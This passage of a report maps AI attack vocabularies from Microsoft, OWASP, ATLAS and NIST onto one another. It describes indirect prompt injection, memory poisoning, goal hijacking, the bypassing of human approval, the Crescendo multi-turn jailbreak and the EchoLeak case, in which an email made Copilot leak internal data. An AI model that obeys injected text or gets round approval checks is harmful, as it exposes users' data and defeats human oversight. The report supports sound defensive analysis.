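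A common source best explains the supply chain entry. Microsoft had covered supply chains in 2019, and ATLAS already used the name "AI Supply Chain Compromise". Microsoft considers it new that a component can alter an agent through ordinary written instructions, without any malicious code.

The red team found that bypassing human approval was the failure it could exploit most consistently. In several exercises, once someone had started the agent, an attack led to serious results such as data theft without any further human action. Microsoft does not report the number of exercises or the success rates in its announcement, so these findings cannot be compared with the memory test.

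### Five threats compared

The table uses the same four verdicts as before but also includes borrowing by Microsoft. The ATLAS column covers the September 2025 additions, and the NIST column covers the January blog and the March taxonomy.

| Threat | Microsoft | OWASP | ATLAS | NIST | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information in memory | Memory poisoning | T1; ASI06 | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | No separate entry | Common source |
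| Too much freedom to act | Excessive agency | Excessive Agency, in the language model list | None | None | Probable borrowing from OWASP |
| A changed goal | Goal hijacking, added in 2026 | T6; ASI01 | No exact match | Agent hijacking | Probable borrowing from OWASP, for the separate category |
| Defeated human approval | Human-in-the-loop bypass | T10; ASI09 | None | None | Common source |
| A false agent identity | Agent impersonation | T9; ASI07 | None | None | Common source |

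OWASP's guide covered memory poisoning before Microsoft's taxonomy did. Bryan and colleagues also cite *AgentPoison*, a research paper on poisoning agents' memory or knowledge bases. Microsoft's case study added evidence about a known attack.

"Excessive agency" is a more distinctive name. OWASP used it for the eighth entry in its 2023 list for language model applications. Bryan and colleagues cite the ninth entry, so they had consulted the list, and they use the same name for much the same problem without crediting OWASP for the name.

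OWASP's influence on Microsoft is less certain for goal hijacking. Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro had used the phrase in 2022 for a kind of prompt injection, so the name alone could have come from research. But Microsoft did not treat goal hijacking as a separate failure in 2025, and began to do so only six months after two of its staff had helped review an OWASP list that ranked Agent Goal Hijack first. Those reviewers might have suggested the name to OWASP, though OWASP's guide already had an entry on goal manipulation. Red team experience could also explain Microsoft's decision. A record of how the team chose the category would settle the question.

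Microsoft and OWASP describe attackers who send people so many approval requests that they stop reading them. Bryan and colleagues cite an older version, in which attackers send repeated login requests to someone's phone. Impersonation is older still, and the S in Microsoft's STRIDE scheme stands for spoofing.

Terms about tools need particular care when matching Microsoft's taxonomy to OWASP's. Microsoft's "tool compromise" means that an attacker has tampered with a tool or its responses, while OWASP's "tool misuse" means that an agent does harm with a tool that works properly. Microsoft's closest term to "tool misuse" is "agent action abuse", which its 2025 taxonomy lists as an effect rather than a failure.

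## Microsoft terms and tools that others did not adopt, and how to translate them

Several of Microsoft's terms and tools have stayed mostly inside the company, including the name "perturbation attack", reprogramming, the question of whether an attack breaks access rules, and the bug bar. Microsoft has since renamed or dropped some of them. The abbreviation XPIA has spread a little further, mainly among people who study Microsoft's products. Crescendo, Microsoft researchers' name for a jailbreak that takes several turns of conversation, appears in NIST's 2025 taxonomy.

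### "Perturbation attack"

NIST and MITRE use "evasion" for what Microsoft's 2019 list calls a perturbation attack. Microsoft has renamed the attack twice, to "adversarial perturbation" in the bug bar supplement and "input perturbation" in the newer severity classification. Marshall and colleagues at Microsoft also gave the more common names "model evasion or mimicry attacks", and Microsoft now gives "model evasion or adversarial examples".

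Microsoft's term "perturbation attack" probably failed to spread because researchers already used "evasion". "Evasion" also describes what the attacker achieves, which suits a catalogue of attackers' aims. Researchers still use "perturbation" for the change to the input, so the word alone is not evidence of Microsoft's influence. For example, Vassilev and colleagues write of "adversarial perturbations of input images" in NIST's taxonomy.

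The two terms also have different thresholds. In Microsoft's 2023 severity classification, input perturbation requires that a clear change to a valid input consistently produce wrong outputs and demonstrably affect security, so a research result that counts as evasion (NISTAML.022) may not count as a vulnerability at Microsoft.

### "Reprogramming"

In the 2019 list, reprogramming means using a crafted query to make a model do a task its creator did not intend. ATLAS and NIST have no entry for it, and OWASP used the word for changing a model's parameters.

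Microsoft did not use the word consistently either. In the bug bar supplement, Marshall and colleagues repeat the definition but give a different kind of example, which they call "an abuse/account takedown scenario". A face recognition service has weak access controls, so outsiders build it into harmful apps such as a deepfake generator. This does not depend on a crafted query, because the outsiders could use the service as it was.

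Microsoft's 2023 classification has no entry for reprogramming. The nearest entry is "command injection", which anpaverd says includes an instruction that makes the model perform a completely different task. But anpaverd excludes cases that affect only the attacker, so the CAPTCHA example in the 2019 list might be out of scope.

Language models may also have made the category less useful. Changing an image classifier's task takes a clever attack, while anyone can change a chatbot's task by asking. A finding labelled "reprogramming" needs a new label that depends on what the attacker did:

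| What the attacker did | Closest label today |
|---|---|
| Crafted an input that made a single-purpose model do another task | Reprogramming, with a note that ATLAS and NIST have no equivalent |
| Gave a language model instructions that overrode the developer's | Prompt injection |
| Changed the model's parameters | Model poisoning |
| Used a working service for a harmful purpose | Abuse of the service |

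### Whether an attack breaks access rules

The 2019 list has a yes-or-no column for whether each attack "violates traditional technological notion of access/authorization", and in the PDF, Siva Kumar and colleagues explain their answers. For a perturbation attack, they write that "it feels like the attacker is not misusing the system", because the attacker sends an image just as any user would. To poison Tay, the attacker only needed to be a Twitter user.

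These explanations are informal. The one for membership inference also compares the attacker to someone sending "a legitimate image", although the example is about hospital patients. Siva Kumar and colleagues promise commentary on access in the web version, but it has only the yes-or-no answers.

MISP copied the answers along with the rest of the list. ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists have no such column. MITRE and NIST describe what access an attacker has, such as the ability to send queries, without judging whether the attacker was allowed to use it that way. That judgement can depend on a contract or on national law, so it would be hard to maintain in a catalogue for readers in many countries. Microsoft and Harvard had lawyers in mind, and they cited a 2018 paper called *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*

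Microsoft still uses part of the idea when it sorts vulnerability reports. It classes working out a model's weights from its answers as model theft, but taking the weights from a badly configured storage account as ordinary information disclosure. An analyst can use this distinction to fill in the 2019 column, entering "no" for the first case and "yes" for the second. The distinction does not show whether either act was legal.

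### Accidents and attacks in one list

Microsoft's 2019 list covers accidents as well as attacks, while NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS leave accidents out.

OWASP's list for language model applications covers both deliberate and accidental failures, often within one entry. Infosecurity Magazine describes excessive agency in the 2026 edition as covering damaging actions that follow "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs". Sensitive information disclosure typically starts when users enter private data by accident. To translate either label into Microsoft's 2019 terms, an analyst has to find out whether someone caused the failure deliberately.

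Microsoft no longer uses the 2019 division in its severity classification. It separates security vulnerabilities, which get a severity rating, from content issues such as hate speech, which it only marks as in or out of scope. It says content issues can come from "system malfunctions or malicious use". Neither group has a category for reward hacking or distributional shifts.

Safety engineers raised a different problem within weeks of the list's publication. On 15 December 2019, Peter Bernard Ladkin shared it, which he had found in Bruce Schneier's newsletter, on a system safety mailing list. Pai (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, replied that many entries were failures of a machine learning component, while others were failures in the process of developing one and would be "potential causes or mechanisms" of the component failures. Pai asked whether it was common to combine the two.

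"Incomplete testing" is a reason why developers might miss a failure, not a way for a model to fail, since a model can work perfectly even if nobody tested it properly. Siva Kumar and colleagues contrast an attacker who alters a system's inputs with a more realistic case, a stop sign that the wind has knocked down. If a self-driving car then fails to stop, the component has failed, and the lack of a realistic test explains why nobody foresaw it.

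The same event could also count as a distributional shift, so someone counting failures by category could count it twice.

Pai's objection is therefore right about this entry, but how much it matters depends on what the list is for. A formal safety analysis needs to separate failures from their causes to estimate how often each failure happens and what would prevent it. A checklist for developers can mix them with less harm, and "incomplete testing" is at least something developers can fix. When translating a finding, it is best to record incomplete testing as a cause and name the failure separately.

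### The bug bar and its successor

Microsoft staff use the bug bar to judge how serious a reported vulnerability is. The 2019 supplement extended the bug bar to attacks on machine learning, but its current web version describes threats without rating them. For severity levels, Marshall and colleagues refer readers to the newer classification, which Microsoft announced in August 2023 and has since revised.

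| 2019 supplement | August 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Perturbation | Input perturbation | Input Perturbation |
| Neural Net Reprogramming | No entry | No entry |
| No entry | Command injection | Prompt Injection |
| Data Poisoning | Data poisoning; model poisoning | No entry |
| Model Stealing | Model stealing | Model Theft |
| Model Inversion | Attribute inference, in part | Attribute Inference; Training Data Reconstruction |
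| Membership Inference | Membership inference | Membership Inference |
| No entry | Prompt extraction | Not a vulnerability |

Two of the changes moved Microsoft towards OWASP's vocabulary. OWASP's 2023 list for language model applications included prompt injection and model theft. That same year, anpaverd chose "command injection" over "prompt injection", reasoning that adding text to a prompt is harmless unless it substantially changes what the model does, and that the command might be in an image rather than text. Microsoft has since adopted "prompt injection" but kept a similar condition, counting an injection only if it has a specific security impact.

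Microsoft's current severity ratings depend on the damage an attack can do. A prompt injection is critical if it can expose another user's data with no action from that user, and important if the user has to click something. Model theft is critical if the model is confidential but low if it is public. Membership inference is never rated higher than moderate.

Other organisations rate different things, so their results are not interchangeable:

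| Scheme | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI classification | Security impact, or the sensitivity of the data or model | Low to critical |
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | How easy an attack is and how much harm it does | 0 to 10 |
| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | Whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, and its technical impact | Values that help a team decide how quickly to act |
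| OWASP Top 10 | The importance of a whole class of risk | A rank |
| ATLAS evidence labels | How well the evidence supports a technique | Feasible, demonstrated or realized |

There is little sign that other companies have adopted Microsoft's classification, probably in part because it relies on Microsoft's own data categories. Many companies also have no published rules on AI flaws that they could add such a table to. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) sorted vendors by their attitude to reports of AI flaws. It found that 46 actively clarified their position, 115 said nothing and 103 were restrictive.

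Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a severity score for jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are helping to draft it. The score may become a shared scheme, and it could cover some of the content problems that Microsoft's classification leaves unrated.

### XPIA and "indirect prompt injection"

XPIA is Microsoft's abbreviation for indirect prompt injection, and people expand it in several ways. Microsoft (2025) used "cross-domain prompt injection" when writing for developers in April 2025. A Microsoft security post about attacks on an assistant's memory uses "cross-prompt injection attack", and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) uses "Cross Prompt Injection Attempt".

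*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines et al., 2024) contrasts XPIA with UPIA, a user prompt injection attack. In UPIA, the user tries to get around the model's safety rules, while in XPIA the user is "an innocent bystander" and often the victim. A request to transfer fifty dollars may be harmless when the account's owner types it but is an attack if someone else has put it in a document, so a defence that looks only at the wording could miss the difference.

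Some organizations outside Microsoft use the term XPIA. Pillar Security lists *Cross-Domain Prompt Injection (XPIA)* as entry 5.16 in its own risk framework and maps it to OWASP's LLM01. CyberInsider uses the term in its report on researcher Håkon Måløy's finding that malicious prompts could spread between Word documents through Copilot. But NIST calls the attack "indirect prompt injection", and OWASP includes it under "prompt injection".

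Even Microsoft does not always use its own abbreviation. In a July article on its defences, Microsoft (2025) wrote "indirect prompt injection" throughout and cited a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues with that phrase in its title. The phrase also has an obvious opposite, "direct prompt injection", and readers can understand it without knowing Microsoft's products.

XPIA translates easily to NISTAML.015, Indirect Prompt Injection. UPIA is harder to translate because the closest NIST entry, NISTAML.018, also covers attacks in which users extract private data or manipulate an agent's tools. If the user only wanted forbidden output, NIST's term "jailbreak" is more exact.

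### Crescendo and spotlighting

Crescendo is a Microsoft name that did spread beyond the company. Vassilev and colleagues credit it with introducing a jailbreak that adapts over several turns, starting with prompts that seem harmless. They add that the attack was first carried out by hand and then automated, with another language model writing the prompts. They use Microsoft's name and cite the research, so this is a documented borrowing.

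NIST kept the name "Crescendo", perhaps because researchers had no established name for the attack, whereas they already used "evasion" for what Microsoft called a "perturbation attack". But NIST has not given Crescendo its own identifier, so a finding about it goes under NISTAML.018, in the misuse group, and the analyst has to note separately that the attack took several turns.

Spotlighting is a defence against indirect prompt injection that helps a model tell a user's instructions from outside text. The idea has spread more than the name. Microsoft describes three versions: delimiting puts markers before and after the outside text, datamarking puts a special character throughout it, and encoding converts it into a format such as base64. In each version, the developer also tells the model not to follow instructions in that text. Microsoft says spotlighting reduces the chance that an attack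 succeeds but cannot eliminate it.

Reddy and Gujral cite the spotlighting paper when they recommend keeping outside content separate, but they call the measure "strict prompt partitioning" and one way of doing it "content source tagging". Vassilev and colleagues, in their advice on direct attacks, describe wrapping a user's input in tags as a "formatting technique". A search for "spotlighting" would miss both passages. "Tagging" is only a partial translation of the term, because it covers delimiting but not encoding.

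### EchoLeak in four vocabularies

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer the employee's question, it could send internal data to the outsider without the employee clicking anything.

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production AI system. They also report no evidence that attackers used it, so it is safer to describe it as a demonstrated flaw than as a data breach.

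The table gives the best label in each vocabulary. The matches are based on the definitions, except for the wording of the CVE record.

| Vocabulary | Label | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2019 list | No exact match; perturbation attack is nearest | The attacker controls something the model reads | The instructions, the victim and the leaked data |
| Microsoft's current classification | Prompt Injection, critical | The impact, and that the victim need not click | That the instructions came from a third party |
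| CVE record | "Ai command injection"; "Information Disclosure" | The affected product and the result | That the injection was indirect |
| ATLAS | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | The attacker's technique | The leak, unless the analyst adds other techniques |
| NIST, 2025 | NISTAML.015, under Privacy Compromises | The indirect route and the attacker's goal | The severity and the need for no click |
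| OWASP, 2026 | LLM01, Prompt Injection; LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure | The cause and the result | Whether the injection was direct or indirect |

The 2019 list fits badly because it was not written with systems like Copilot in mind. Its access column doesn't help much either. Anyone may send an email, so the sender broke no access rule by sending one, but the data was not theirs to read. A plain "yes" or "no" in that column would leave out one of these facts.

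In the **CVE record**, Microsoft used "command injection", the term from its 2023 classification. The record also has a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw. That code has changed, so analysts may find two codes for the same flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy that Spain's cybersecurity institute last modified in August 2025, has CWE-77, for command injection. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a more recent copy, has CWE-74, a broader category for injection.

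For **ATLAS**, Cohesity maps indirect prompt injection in general to AML.T0051, AML.T0093 and AML.T0061, but only the first two fit EchoLeak. AML.T0051 has a sub-technique, AML.T0051.001, for the indirect form. AML.T0093 is for getting a prompt into a system through a public-facing application, which fits the email. AML.T0061 is for prompts that copy themselves, as in Måløy's Word attack. An analyst could add Data from AI Services to record the leak.

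Zenity's ATLAS case study about fraudulent bank details involves the same product, but that attack corrupts an answer, while EchoLeak exposes data.

In **NIST's taxonomy**, NISTAML.015 needs to be cited with its heading because it appears under availability, integrity and privacy. The analyst can add NISTAML.039, Compromising connected resources, since the data came from the files and mail that Copilot could reach. The easiest mistake is to choose NISTAML.018. The index lists it as "Prompt Injection", but Vassilev and colleagues use it for attacks in which the attacker is the system's main user. OWASP's "Prompt Injection" also covers attacks by third parties, so LLM01 does not always translate to NISTAML.018.

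With **OWASP**, the main danger is the numbering. Reddy and Gujral published their analysis in 2025 but used the numbers from OWASP's 2023 list. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the 2026 order, in which four of the five numbers they used now mean something else:

| Number | 2023 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
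| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |

OWASP's LLM06 has had a different meaning in each of three editions, and in the 2025 edition it means Excessive Agency. An OWASP number is therefore ambiguous without the year.

### Why the severity scores differ

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, gave it 7.5 (high). GCVE shows both sets of ratings. Microsoft and the database both rated the attack as easy, requiring no account or click, and said it could seriously harm confidentiality.

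Microsoft and NIST disagree on two points. Microsoft decided that the flaw affected resources beyond the vulnerable component, which CVSS calls a change of scope, and that it had a low impact on integrity. NIST's database records neither. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, the change of scope alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the integrity impact alone would raise it to 8.2. Together they raise it to 9.3.

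Aim Labs called EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation" because outside text had made the model use internal data. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, doubted that this needed a new term. In his view, the underlying problem has always been that language models cannot take account of where each piece of text came from. An analyst can keep "LLM scope violation" as Aim Labs' description, but the term has no identifier in any of the four vocabularies.

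CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assessed the flaw with SSVC. It recorded no exploitation, but rated the attack as automatable and its technical impact as total. A flaw can be "critical" with no recorded exploitation, because "critical" describes the damage an attack could do.

### Matching causes with causes

Many bad translations match a label for an attacker's goal with a label for the attacker's method. *SoK* (2026), which compares prompt injection taxonomies, shows how little the two overlap. Its own taxonomy, PIAtlas, covers how attackers construct a prompt. It compares this with a 2024 classification by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who sorted attacks by their effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Most of Rehberger's entries, including "loss of confidentiality", had no place in PIAtlas. Only three of his entries involved construction, such as the use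 of invisible characters.

A good record of EchoLeak therefore includes both "Prompt Injection", which is the method, and "Sensitive Information Disclosure", which is the result.

Official mappings can save some of this work. OWASP (2026) maps its list for language model applications to NIST, ATLAS, CWE and its own list for agents. The crosswalk in OWASP's *Resources Library* covers 51 vulnerabilities from four lists. OWASP does not name Microsoft's 2019 list or severity classification in the first mapping, so an analyst who starts with a Microsoft term will usually have to match the definitions by hand before using that mapping.
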